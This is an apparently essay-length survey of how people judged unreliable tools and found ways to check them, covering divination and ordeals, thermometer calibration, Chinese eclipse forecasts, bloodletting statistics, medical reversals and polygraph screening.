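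Among the Azande, identifying a witch often eased tensions. The accused usually blew water over the wing of the chicken that had died in the poison oracle and wished the patient well, and he could say that if he was a witch, he had not known it. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle while he lived among them, and found it as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew. But before colonial rule, if a prince's oracle confirmed that someone had killed by witchcraft, that person might have to pay compensation or die.

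### Whether users wanted accurate answers

Many scholars have concluded that divination must have served some purpose other than getting information, such as easing anxiety, supporting a king's authority or settling disputes. The anthropologist Martin Holbraad, quoted in *Divination* (Hong, 2025), objected to the idea that people use divination to learn about the world, writing that it would be an "astonishingly bad" way to do so. Hong suspects that some anthropologists reject this idea partly because they do not want to call the people they study mistaken.

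There is good evidence that users of divination cared about accuracy. Hong and Henrich point out that users repeated tests. Tiv diviners in Nigeria in the 1950s wanted at least four signs to agree. Greek generals performed divinations several times before important decisions, which would have been odd if they already had a favourable sign and only wanted to encourage their troops. People also paid more for diviners with good reputations.

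Hong spent four months with two farming peoples in south-western China, the Yi and the Wa. Of 76 villagers he interviewed, 96 per cent thought some diviners were better than others. All 16 people asked about consulting several diviners compared it to getting a second medical opinion. He also asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic worked. Their answers averaged 64 per cent but varied widely, and 9 per cent of the adults said these practices never worked.

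The Yi have a separate procedure for checking a diagnosis. One diviner stirs egg yolk into water and reads from the bubbles which animal the family should sacrifice to cure an illness. A doubtful client can then ask a second diviner whether the sacrifice will work, and this diviner burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the sign is bad, the client repeats the process with another animal until he gets a good one. If good signs appear at random half the time, he needs two rounds on average and will always get confirmation eventually. Unlike the Azande procedure, which allowed the oracle to return no verdict, the Yi procedure stops only when the two diviners agree.

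These findings count against the view that divination was never meant to provide information. Even its proposed social benefits usually depend on some people believing in it, as Hong and Henrich note, because a general cannot encourage soldiers with an omen they think is nonsense. But a tool may survive for reasons other than the ones people have for using it. A family may consult an oracle to find out who is to blame, and the village may keep it because its verdicts end quarrels.

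### How selective reports could sustain belief

Hong and Henrich built a computer model to explain why people who want accurate answers might keep using a tool that doesn't provide them. Each person in the model has an estimate of how often the tool works, based on two numbers. The first, α, is the amount of evidence in its favour, and the second, β, is the amount against it. The average estimate is

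α / (α + β)

People in the model learn from failure. Someone with α = 3 and β = 1 expects the tool to work 75 per cent of the time. One failure raises β to 2 and lowers the estimate to 60 per cent, and ten failures would lower it to about 21 per cent.

The simulation then goes through the same steps in every generation:

1. Each newcomer starts with the same initial values of α and β, which represent how plausible the tool seems before any evidence.
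2. He hears how it worked for some members of the previous generation. People report all successes but leave out a share θ of the failures.
3. He also sees who used the tool, and treats use as evidence that it works and non-use as evidence that it does not.
4. He decides whether to use it himself. The model draws a value p at random from the range of success rates he considers likely, and he uses the tool if p × b is greater than c, where b is the benefit of success and c is the cost.
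5. If he uses it, he updates his estimate again from the result, and the next generation learns from him.

People in the model do not ask whether things would have gone just as well without the tool. Hong and Henrich consider this realistic, since many problems go away on their own. Volunteers made the same mistake with useless drugs.

In the illustrated runs, the tool succeeds 10 per cent of the time. When people began with little belief in it, their average estimate of its success rate settled at about 11 per cent. With a stronger initial belief, the estimate settled at 22 per cent (α = 10) or 34 per cent (α = 20). Experience never removed the effect of the initial belief, because each generation started with it afresh. Leaving out 30 or 60 per cent of failures also raised the estimate.

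The third source of error is that people's actions don't show how much they doubt. If a cure is worth five times what the diviner charges, anyone who thinks the chance of success is over 20 per cent should pay. A villager who puts the chance at 25 per cent will therefore pay, as will one who puts it at 90 per cent, and their neighbours may take both for firm believers. In the simulations, this had a small effect on its own. The average estimate was about 9 per cent when the benefit was five times the cost and about 14 per cent when it was ten or twenty times the cost. The effect was larger in combination with the other sources of error, and people who began as sceptics could still end up overestimating the tool.

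A simple calculation shows how much concealment the model would need to explain the Yi villagers' answers. If people learned only from reports, the success rate they heard about would be

r / [r + (1 − θ)(1 − r)]

where r is the true rate. When r is 10 per cent, reports have to leave out about 94 per cent of failures before the tool seems to work 64 per cent of the time. But people recover from many illnesses whatever they do. If half of all patients get better anyway, leaving out 44 per cent of failures is enough. If 64 per cent get better anyway, nobody has to hide anything, and the villagers are reporting the success rate correctly but giving the diviner credit for it.

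The model shows that belief in a useless tool can persist among people who learn from evidence, even if nobody sets out to deceive them, but it doesn't show that belief persisted this way in any particular place. Hong and Henrich chose the model's values rather than measuring them, and they say that nobody yet knows how much weight people give to stories, other people's behaviour and their own experience. Their strongest historical support is for selective reporting, which they find in Chinese texts on divination and rainmaking. The Shang bones also suggest it.

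### Randomness as an advantage

The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed in 1957 that some divination lasted because its answers were random. His example was the Naskapi, hunters in Labrador who held the shoulder blade of a caribou over hot coals and used the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. Hunters who choose for themselves tend to return to places where they have done well. If the animals learn to avoid those places, the hunters would do better to go somewhere unpredictable, and reading a burnt bone can help them choose such a place.

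Suppose the caribou are in one of two valleys. Hunters who follow their habits find them only 30 per cent of the time, because the herd has learned to avoid the usual valley. Hunters who use a bone that picks a valley at random, like a coin toss, find them 50 per cent of the time. In the formula for usefulness, r is 0.5 and r₀ is 0.3, so the bone improves the hunt although it contains no information about where the caribou are. The hunters don't need to understand this, and it may even help if they believe the bone shows where the herd is, since they would otherwise be tempted to overrule it.

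Moore offered this explanation as a possibility, and it depends on several conditions. The herd has to respond to where people hunt, which is doubtful if the season and the weather mostly determine its route. The hunters have to go where the marks on the bone point. The marks also have to be random in practice, but a hunter who reads a crack as pointing towards a valley where he saw fresh tracks last week is relying on his own knowledge. That might improve his chances, but it would make Moore's explanation unnecessary.

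Moore's theory also covers only a few kinds of decision, because being unpredictable helps against an opponent that learns, such as prey or an enemy army. Illness and rain do not adapt to a diviner's habits, so the theory cannot explain why the Azande or the Shang kings asked about them.

### Ordeals and quarrels

The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* that medieval European trials by ordeal did separate the innocent from the guilty. From the ninth to the thirteenth century, courts sometimes ordered an ordeal when they could not decide a case by other evidence. In one kind, the defendant carried a piece of red-hot iron for nine paces, and a priest then sealed his hand in a bandage. If the hand was clean after three days, the court took this as God's judgment that he was innocent.

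His argument depends on defendants' beliefs. A guilty man who thinks God will let the iron burn him expects to be injured and convicted, so he prefers to confess or settle with his accuser. An innocent man expects a miracle and agrees to the ordeal. The priest can therefore infer that anyone willing to carry the iron is innocent, and he makes sure that the iron is cool enough not to burn him or that his hand looks clean.

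Trial by ordeal can work without complete faith in it. Suppose a guilty man would lose 10 units if the ordeal convicted him, counting the burn, and 4 if he settled. If he thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of escaping conviction, he expects to lose 7 by taking the ordeal, so he settles. If he thinks the chance is 70 per cent, he expects to lose only 3, so he takes the ordeal. The method works as long as few guilty people are that sceptical.

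Leeson's best evidence comes from Várad, now Oradea in Romania, where the church kept a register of hot-iron ordeals between 1208 and 1235. He counts 208 ordeals with a known result, and the person passed in 130 of them, or 62.5 per cent, which would be surprising if people were really carrying red-hot iron. *The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony* (1999) counts 345 cases in the 14 years for which the register has information, and finds that many ended before anyone carried the iron. The parties settled in 61 cases, somebody failed to appear in 29, and somebody confessed in 26. In 1220 a man called Saden was ready to carry the iron in a dispute over an ox when his opponent, Zauida, gave up and said he had taken the ox mistakenly believing it was his.

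Zauida behaved much as the theory predicts, but the failures are harder to explain. If only innocent people went through with the ordeal, then all 78 who failed at Várad were innocent, and more than a third of the completed ordeals gave the wrong result. If some of them were guilty, they were not as afraid of God's judgement as the theory assumes. The pass rate also fits other explanations. Some historians have argued that priests used ordeals to show mercy, and merciful priests would acquit guilty people too. Nobody can now find out who was guilty, so the accuracy of the ordeals cannot be determined from the register.

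*Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010), a medievalist's reply to Leeson, objects that his theory needs cynical priests and a population that never suspected them. It cites the case of Sentemir, whom a monastery near Barcelona accused in 988 of having a will burned. Sentemir offered to put his hand in boiling water, trusting incantations to protect him. The water burned him and he confessed. He was apparently guilty, yet he had volunteered. A reader of the reply pointed out that the case is not decisive, because the Church stood to inherit if he failed. The Church also preserved most of the records, so cases it won may be over-represented.

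The same reply offers what seems a better explanation. Medieval courts were often too weak to enforce a verdict, so they tried to get the parties to agree. An ordeal was a last resort when one side refused to compromise, and its outcome was uncertain. According to the reply, which draws on the historian Stephen White's study of western France, people proposed ordeals and then avoided them more often than they carried them out. The threat of an ordeal could therefore help end a dispute even if the ordeal itself was no more accurate than chance.

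Leeson has made a related argument that oracles, including the Azande one, are a way of settling minor quarrels. Suppose two neighbours both want to use a path. If one insists and the other yields, the first gains 4 and the second gets nothing. If both yield, they gain 2 each, and if both insist, they fight and lose 4 each. Without any way of coordinating, the balanced strategy is for each to insist a third of the time, which gains each of them 1.33 on average. If an oracle picks one at random to insist and the other to yield, they gain 2 each on average. The one told to yield has no reason to disobey as long as he expects his neighbour to insist, because getting nothing is better than losing 4.

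In this role the oracle has to be fair and public but need not be accurate, and the Azande double test did produce a fair result. Hong mentions a similar idea from the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, that divination is convincing partly because its verdicts do not seem to depend on what the diviner wants. It is less clear that Azande practice matched the example. The accuser chose which names to put to the oracle, so his neighbour could be found guilty while he was never tested himself. The Azande also asked about journeys, marriages and illness, which often involved no quarrel.

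### Where any answer would do

Quarrelling Azande neighbours and medieval courts trying to end a feud needed an accepted answer more than a correct one. If someone had secretly replaced the answers from divination with random ones, the neighbours would not have noticed and the courts would have lost little. Random answers to Shang questions about sacrifices would also have gone undetected, because no later event could show that an ancestor would have preferred a different offering.

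The Shang court seems to have moved towards questions whose answers could not be checked. According to Kern, the inscriptions became more routine and covered fewer topics over time, until most of them concerned the king's sacrifices. A king who asked only about sacrifices did not risk a wrong answer about the weather, whereas a later Chinese astronomer who predicted an eclipse could be wrong in front of the whole court. The change would make sense if the king's authority depended on having answers from the spirits and contradictions threatened it. Alternatively, kings may have kept asking about rain after their scribes stopped recording those questions.

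Illness and war are different because wrong answers can kill people. Doctors who treat the Yi and Wa told Hong that traditional healing often delays medical treatment until an illness is more dangerous, for example until appendicitis has become acute. The villages can survive such losses because most illnesses pass and the harvest does not depend on the diviner. In war, a general who relied on reading animal livers was at no disadvantage against an enemy who did the same.

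That protection lasts only until someone arrives with better tools. Hong and Henrich note that Japan and China practised divination for millennia before turning to Western science and technology in the nineteenth century, after they encountered Western weapons. Japan banned some of the practices it now called superstitions, and Chinese reformers later tried to eradicate divination. Hong and Henrich conclude that societies find this change very hard to make on their own and often need outside pressure.

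## How medicine, thermometry and astronomy acquired checks

Diviners kept their clients for millennia partly because nobody could show that their answers were wrong. Early users of thermometers couldn't check their readings either, because nobody knew the true temperatures. Doctors who bled their patients had a similar problem, as did astronomers at the Chinese court, who had to say both when an eclipse would happen and what it meant. People in all three fields eventually found ways to check some of their answers, although none of them started with a reference that everyone trusted.

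### Testing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Checking a thermometer's reading against the true temperature requires another thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang analysed this circularity in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains the problem. To measure a quantity X that cannot be observed directly, such as temperature, an experimenter observes Y instead, such as the height of mercury in a tube, and needs a law X = f(Y) to infer X. But finding f by experiment requires knowing both X and Y, and X is the quantity the experimenter is trying to measure.

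The problem mattered in practice because thermometers disagreed. Suppose a maker marks 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, then divides the space between into equal parts. Thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100, but when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. No one can tell from the readings alone which liquid, if any, expands evenly as the temperature rises.

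In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a way to test thermometers. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated how warm each mixture should be. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees, for example, should give 50. Mercury came closest to his calculations. On his scale, where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on the mercury thermometer, 33.7 on the alcohol one and 19.2 on the water one.

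De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton rejected this and argued that the mixtures of hot and cold water were warmer than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they were cooler. To settle this by experiment, they would have needed a thermometer they all trusted.

Henri Victor Regnault avoided these theories in the 1840s by asking for less. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a property known as comparability. The test assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers failed, because their readings depended on the glass:

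| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Regnault then compared two thermometers that contained air at different densities. Between 0 and about 340 degrees, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

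Agreement between thermometers proves little by itself. Thermometers with the number 20 painted on them would agree perfectly, and real ones might share a fault. Regnault's test was informative because he varied the density of the air, which could easily have made the readings diverge. It still did not show that air expands evenly with temperature. A thermometer filled with another gas read almost three degrees lower than the air thermometer at about 320 degrees, and if thermometers of each type had agreed among themselves, comparability could not have shown which type was right. NYU also points out that Regnault's tests covered only fairly low temperatures, which left measurements of the heat of a potter's kiln in doubt.

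Regnault used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. He had just discredited mercury thermometers, but the tubes held very little air. If their volume had been 1 per cent of the main bulb's, a one-degree error in the mercury thermometer would have changed the final reading by a few hundredths of a degree at most.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and correcting it with the results of an inquiry. People first trusted thermometers because the readings rose in things that felt hot. Thermometers then showed that touch was unreliable, since lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. Later in the nineteenth century, William Thomson and James Joule used ordinary thermometers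 to measure how real gases depart from the ideal gas of theory, then used the results to correct gas thermometers.

This circularity does little harm when the corrections are small. If a thermometer's scale is off by 1 per cent and a physicist uses it to measure a correction of half a degree, the correction will be wrong by only 0.005 of a degree. But repeating the process never produces a final proof. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault could always have varied another condition, so he had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

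### Judging an instrument by its results

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that judging an instrument by its results can be circular when scientists look for something nobody has detected before. They consider the instrument good because it gives good results, and the results good because they came from a good instrument. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes this problem, known as the experimenters' regress, as a challenge to the belief that experiments can settle such questions by themselves.

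Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Whether the fault lay in Weber's detector or in theirs depended on whether the waves were there. Collins writes in his account for Cardiff University that each negative result could have meant either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. In his view, the dispute ended around 1975 because Richard Garwin published a firmly negative conclusion and others then did the same, although the results were ambiguous.

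The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate a detector by testing it on something they already understand. They could give a bar an electrical push of known energy and see whether the detector recorded it. According to Cardiff University, Collins answered that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept this kind of calibration. The objection has some merit, because a detector that responds to an electrical push might not respond in the same way to a gravitational wave, just as AlphaFold's record with known proteins may not carry over to unusual ones.

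Some of the evidence against Weber was harder to dismiss. A real wave would have reached two distant detectors at almost the same moment, so Weber looked for moments when both recorded something. Nautilus mentions that he had compared data recorded four hours apart. He had found "simultaneous" signals where there could not have been any, which counted against his analysis whether or not gravitational waves existed. Collins is right that scientists have to agree on which test cases are fair, but they can often find one whose answer nobody disputes.

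Gravitational-wave physicists later tested themselves this way on purpose. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false signal to the data, and their colleagues found it before learning it was false. LIGO detected a real wave in 2015.

### Eclipse forecasts at the Chinese court

The Astronomical Bureau in Beijing issued the calendar, predicted eclipses, interpreted omens and chose auspicious times for ceremonies. Its eclipse predictions were the easiest to check, because rivals could write down the predicted times in advance and then watch the sky.

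Three methods competed over a partial solar eclipse on 21 June 1629: the traditional Chinese one, a Muslim one that had come from Persia, and the European one used by Jesuit missionaries. Di Serego Alighieri and Corsi (2020), in *The Eclipse of 21 June 1629 in Beijing*, compared the forecasts with the court's observation and with a reconstruction based on NASA's calculations:

| | Start | End | Duration | Sun's diameter covered |
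|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese forecast | 10:45 | 12:45 | 2 h | 34% |
| Muslim forecast | 11:45 | 13:45 | 2 h | 59% |
| Western forecast | 10:47 | 12:06 | 1 h 19 min | 20% |
| Court's observation | 11:15 | 12:45 | 1 h 30 min | 30% |
| Reconstruction | 11:01 | 12:30 | 1 h 29 min | 17% |

Di Serego Alighieri and Corsi score the contest only 3–2 for the Jesuits' Western method over the Chinese one. The Western forecast was closer on the eclipse's start, duration and size, and the Chinese forecast was closer on its middle and end. The historian Lü Lingfeng had concluded from slightly different figures that the Western forecast was worse. In popular accounts, however, the Jesuits won outright. The historian Daniel Boorstin even wrote that they had correctly predicted an eclipse of two minutes, when it lasted about an hour and a half.

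Without a modern reconstruction, the court had to judge the forecasts by its own observation. The Chinese method matched the observed end exactly and was closer on the size, while the Western method was closer on the duration and, by two minutes, on the start, so the result looks more like a draw. The observed times were also about a quarter of an hour late, possibly because an instrument was misaligned, which made them about as inaccurate as the two better forecasts of the start.

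Yet in September the emperor ordered the calendar reformed by the Western method. He gave the job to Xu Guangqi, an official and Christian convert who also compiled the surviving figures. Xu says in a memorial of that year that the emperor approved the reform because the calendar's prediction had not matched the eclipse (translated in Cheung and Neather, *Xu Guangqi*). A single eclipse could show that the official method needed repair, but it was poor evidence for what should replace it.

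Ten officials of the Bureau later signed a statement that they had doubted European astronomy in 1629, but that explanations and repeated observations of the stars, sun and moon had persuaded them. The emperor had just ordered them to study it, so they had some reason to speak well of it. The European method also produced errors in eclipse calculations, which *Adapting and accepting the European astronomical system* treats as one of the obstacles to its acceptance.

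A much clearer test took place in December 1668. By then the Jesuits had run the Bureau and lost control of it, and its director was Yang Guangxian, who wanted to restore the older methods. At the suggestion of the Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest, the fourteen-year-old Kangxi emperor asked both sides to predict the length of the noon shadow of an upright rod. According to Cullen (2022), Yang and his deputy first claimed they could do this, but then had to admit they could not. Verbiest's predictions succeeded on three successive days. Jami (2015) reports in *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)* that officials verified them. After further tests, the emperor put Verbiest in charge of the calendar.

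Verbiest had chosen a test that suited him, and the emperor had political reasons to overturn a decision of the regents who had ruled in his name. Even so, the result was hard to dispute, because the test required no accurate clock and anyone who could measure a shadow could see who was right.

### The omens that nobody could test

A few years earlier, Yang had defeated the Jesuits in a dispute that no measurement could have settled. In 1664 he made many accusations against Adam Schall, the Jesuit who then ran the Bureau. Jami cites the historian Huang Yi-Long's conclusion that the most damaging one concerned the burial of an emperor's infant son in 1658. The burial had taken place at an inauspicious time, and Yang claimed that this had killed the child's mother and then the emperor himself. Both had died of smallpox, but their deaths seemed to prove him right. Nobody could test his claim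 by repeating the burial at a different time. The authorities pardoned Schall but beheaded five Christian astronomers.

When the Jesuits returned, the court replaced its methods of calculation but kept its omens. The calendar had always contained notes on lucky and unlucky days as well as dates. Liu (2020), in *When Missionary Astronomy Encountered Chinese Astrology*, explains that Schall reformed the timings and also hoped to base the notes on European astrology. Verbiest spent about a decade forecasting the weather from the positions of the planets. Anyone can see when a weather forecast is wrong, and the authorities eventually abandoned his forecasts and restored Chinese astrology, whose warnings were harder to refute.

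The Bureau was still reading omens long afterwards. Brown's *From Fenye to Fengshui* (2024) describes a system that linked regions of China to parts of the sky. When a comet appeared in 1821, the Bureau announced that it foretold soldiers and fire, or possibly great floods, and the system pointed to a district beside the Yellow River. The emperor admitted that the theory was hard to understand, but he ordered officials to inspect the dikes day and night. Brown suggests he may have believed the warning, wanted to spur the local officials into action, or both. Inspecting weak dikes was useful either way. In 1863 Prince Gong reported that the appearance of Venus in daylight meant war in the north-west, where a rebellion had begun the year before. Similar reports continued into the early twentieth century.

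According to a passage quoted in *Don't listen to the sceptics* (Morgan, 2019), solar eclipses gave astronomers an excellent check on the calendar but kept their astrological meaning. The Bureau could improve its forecasts of when eclipses would occur, but no later event could correct its account of what heaven had meant by them.

Political pressure could also override a check that worked. In *Solar eclipse 1730*, Ping-Ying Chang describes how the emperor, the Jesuits and the Bureau's officials all knew beforehand that the official forecast of an eclipse would probably fail. Ministers praised the emperor and denied that the forecast had failed, and the astronomers had to keep quiet.

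### Counting patients who had been bled

European doctors bled their patients for more than two thousand years. *Once upon a time, inflammation* gives examples from France. The surgeon Ambroise Paré bled one young man 27 times in four days. The physician Guy Patin, who praised the remedy's miracles, bled his wife 12 times for pleurisy and his son 20 times for a fever. One doctor explained that bleeding removed the bad blood and left the good.

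Experience seemed to support bloodletting. As in the experiments on illusions of causality, most patients recovered, and a doctor who bled everyone had no untreated patients for comparison. Doctors also tended to bleed patients when their fevers were at their worst, after which many fevers fall on their own. If a patient died, the doctor could believe he had started the bleeding too late.

Even a doctor who suspected that bleeding did harm would have struggled to see it in his own practice. If bleeding raised the death rate in pneumonia from 25 to 30 per cent, a doctor who bled twenty such patients a year would lose one extra patient a year. To meet the standard of evidence used earlier for oracles, he would need about 1,250 patients who had been bled and as many who had not, and treating that many would take him 125 years.

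In *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, which appeared in English in 1834, the Paris physician Pierre Louis recommended a "numerical method" of classifying symptoms and post-mortem findings by how often they occurred. He also applied counting to bloodletting. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a review from the period, reports that he collected 78 cases of pneumonia, 28 of them fatal. Doctors had bled all 78 patients, usually two or three times, taking 10 to 15 ounces each time.

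Since all the patients had been bled, Louis compared early treatment with late. Another review, titled *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* after his own work, gives his figures. Of 41 patients first bled during the first four days of the disease, 18 (44 per cent) died. Of 36 first bled between the fifth and ninth days, 9 (25 per cent) died. Louis called this result "frightful". If early bleeding cured pneumonia, the first group should have done better.

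Louis considered whether the patients' ages, the severity of their illness or their other treatments could explain the figures, and argued that they did not. But the comparison was weak for other reasons. If timing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The groups also differed in a way that checking ages could not correct. A patient who died on the third day could only belong to the early group, because he did not live to be first bled on the fifth. This made early bleeding look worse than it was.

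Louis's figures were less decisive than *The Decline and Fall of Materia Medica* suggests. The paper credits him with demonstrating that bloodletting was ineffective and dangerous, and calls it hard to understand why doctors continued with it for so long. But a doctor who fully accepted his figures could have concluded that he should bleed his patients later, not that he should stop. Louis himself wrote that the treatment's usefulness was limited. Doctors who preferred heavier bleeding could also say that he had tested too small a dose.

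Some French physicians also objected that an average could not tell them how to treat the patient in front of them. Those who gave up bleeding often had nothing better to offer a frightened family, and many physicians still deferred to ancient authorities. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, but together they help explain the delay. Still, Louis's work gave doctors something besides theory to argue about. *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases* records that an American translation of his book existed by 1837, with an appendix on his results by a physician at the Massachusetts General Hospital.

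### Tests of established treatments

Louis lacked a group of similar patients who had not received the treatment. Randomised trials, which became common only after the Second World War, create such a group by randomly assigning patients to treatments. Researchers usually run these trials on new treatments but sometimes test one that doctors already use. If that treatment proves no better than doing less, or than the practice it replaced, they call the result a medical reversal.

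In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40 per cent) reversed the practice, 138 supported it and 79 were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), a later review by the same group, identified 396 reversals.

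The share of all medical practices that fail may differ from 40 per cent, because researchers do not randomly choose which practices to test. They have more reason to run an expensive trial when they doubt a treatment, and editors at a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 practices and that 100 of them do not work. If researchers test half of the useless practices but only 5 per cent of the others, they will run 50 trials of useless practices and 45 of useful ones. About 53 per cent of the trials will be reversals, although only 10 per cent of the practices fail. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers may never test a useless treatment that nobody doubts.

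The proportion of reversals depends heavily on the sample. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers ten years of leading cancer journals and finds 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials, or 4 per cent. Only 495 of those trials concerned established practices, and the reversals make up 13 per cent of these. Neither figure measures how many patients received the treatments, since a rare operation counts as much as a drug that millions of people take.

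Some reversals may also be mistaken, because a trial can miss a real benefit. Of the cancer review's 68 candidate reversals, systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, confirmed 20 and contradicted four, which the researchers removed. For 41 of the rest, nobody had combined the evidence. Still, the counts establish that a profession with excellent methods of checking can use a worthless treatment for years if nobody applies those methods to it.

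### What the successful checks had in common

Each of these checks relied on a flawed reference but could still be useful if the flaw did not affect the comparison. The Chinese court recorded the 1629 eclipse as starting and ending about fifteen minutes later than it did, but the error cancelled out of the duration, which the court measured to within about a minute. Regnault's mercury thermometer was unreliable too, but he used it where its errors hardly mattered. When the flaw does affect the comparison, as when only patients who survive four days can join the late group, collecting more cases does not help.

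The people making the checks also could not explain away a failure. Verbiest had to state the length of a shadow before the sun cast it, and Louis had to count the patients who died as well as those who recovered. By contrast, the Bureau could read a comet as a sign of war, fire or flood, and if the year was quiet, the emperor could conclude that his precautions had worked.

Progress often came from asking a narrower question. Regnault tested whether air thermometers agreed with each other because he could not find out whether air gave the true temperature. Louis counted how many patients died because he could not tell whether bleeding restored the body's balance. An institution can therefore become very good at checking part of what a tool does while leaving the most important claims untested. The Bureau's accurate eclipse times may even have made people trust its omens more, although the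 times were not evidence that the omens were right.

For a check to change practice, someone also had to be able to act on its result. Kangxi could replace his chief astronomer within months of the shadow test, while bloodletting continued until thousands of doctors had separately changed their minds. Central authority let the Bureau adopt a better method quickly, but in 1730 it also let an emperor have a failed forecast declared a success.

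## Investigations of lie detectors and fake bomb detectors

Security agencies have kept using some instruments for years after official investigators found little or no evidence that they work. The polygraph, or lie detector, has some accuracy, but probably not enough for screening staff. The ADE 651 and the GT200, hand-held "bomb detectors" that British businessmen sold abroad, had none. Users were looking for something rare, such as a spy or a car bomb, and seldom found out when they had missed one.

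### What the polygraph measures

A polygraph examiner compares a person's pulse, breathing and sweating across a series of questions, looking for stronger reactions to the relevant ones. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, and an honest person may sweat for fear that the examiner will not believe him. The National Research Council mentions evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty.

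For its 2003 review, the Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so in most cases the researchers knew who was lying. Examiners told liars from truthful people "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". The Council thought even these results overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, where people and conditions vary more.

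In screening, the examiner has no specific incident to ask about, so he has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An employee who once complained to his wife about a project may not know whether that counts. Screening job applicants is even harder, because it means predicting what they will do from what they have done. Someone who lies about having taken drugs will not necessarily become a spy. The Council found only one field study that directly tested accuracy with applicants, and it was flawed.

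The agencies' own records could not fill this gap. According to the National Research Council, it was unclear whether agencies counted a test as successful only when it exposed a serious security breach or whenever it led someone to admit to anything. The agencies also did not collect data in a form that would let anyone calculate the test's accuracy. An agency usually learns whether a test was right only if someone fails and then confesses, so confirmed cases would mostly be successes, as were the outcomes that Shang scribes carved on their oracle bones.

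### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even an agency that knew its test's accuracy would have trouble finding spies, because there are so few of them. The Council illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect from a polygraph. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would score 0.5.

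The results also depend on how strong a reaction the agency counts as a failure. The Council compared a "suspicious" threshold, which fails many people, with a "friendly" one, which fails few:

| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Friendly threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious threshold, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies.

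The chance that someone who fails is a spy is

P(spy | fails) = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of spies among the people tested, h is the share of spies who fail, and f is the share of loyal people who fail. With b at 0.001, h at 0.8 and f at 0.16, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. If half the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, the same test gives 83 per cent. A detective may therefore have good reason to value a machine that is of little use for screening.

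Doctors who screen for a rare disease have the same problem, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and no such test exists for lying. An agency could repeat the polygraph, which would help a good deal if the errors were independent. With the suspicious threshold, about five spies and 41 loyal employees would then fail three times in a row. But an honest person who reacts strongly because the question embarrasses him will probably do so again.

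### Confessions and deterrence

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it is useful even if it is bad at detecting lies, because people who fear the test confess or behave better. *Department of Defense Polygraph Program* (Jacobson, 1987) summarises a Pentagon report to Congress for 1986 that emphasised the polygraph's value as a deterrent.

The best evidence about confessions comes from a 2011 study by contractors for the Department of Defense. They counted 43,434 polygraph tests in a year, about 95 per cent of them for screening. Over five months, examiners at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, obtained 1,555 admissions, a rate of 20.7 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent in the Pentagon's other programmes. Unlike examiners in those programmes, NSA examiners could ask whether people had lied on their security forms. Earlier research found that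 about 38 per cent of people with reportable offences left them off the form.

Of the NSA's admissions, 1,470 concerned a person's general suitability and 85 concerned counterintelligence. Many probably gave the agency information it would not otherwise have had. However, the study did not compare the polygraph with an ordinary interview, so it cannot show how many people would have confessed anyway. The National Research Council also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. In the formula for usefulness, the confessions count toward s, the good a tool does regardless of whether its output is correct.

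A former CIA officer who took about a dozen polygraph tests describes how examiners prompt admissions in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. When an examiner hints that the chart shows something odd, applicants may volunteer details such as an undeclared relationship or drug use decades earlier. The examiner can give this hint whatever the chart shows.

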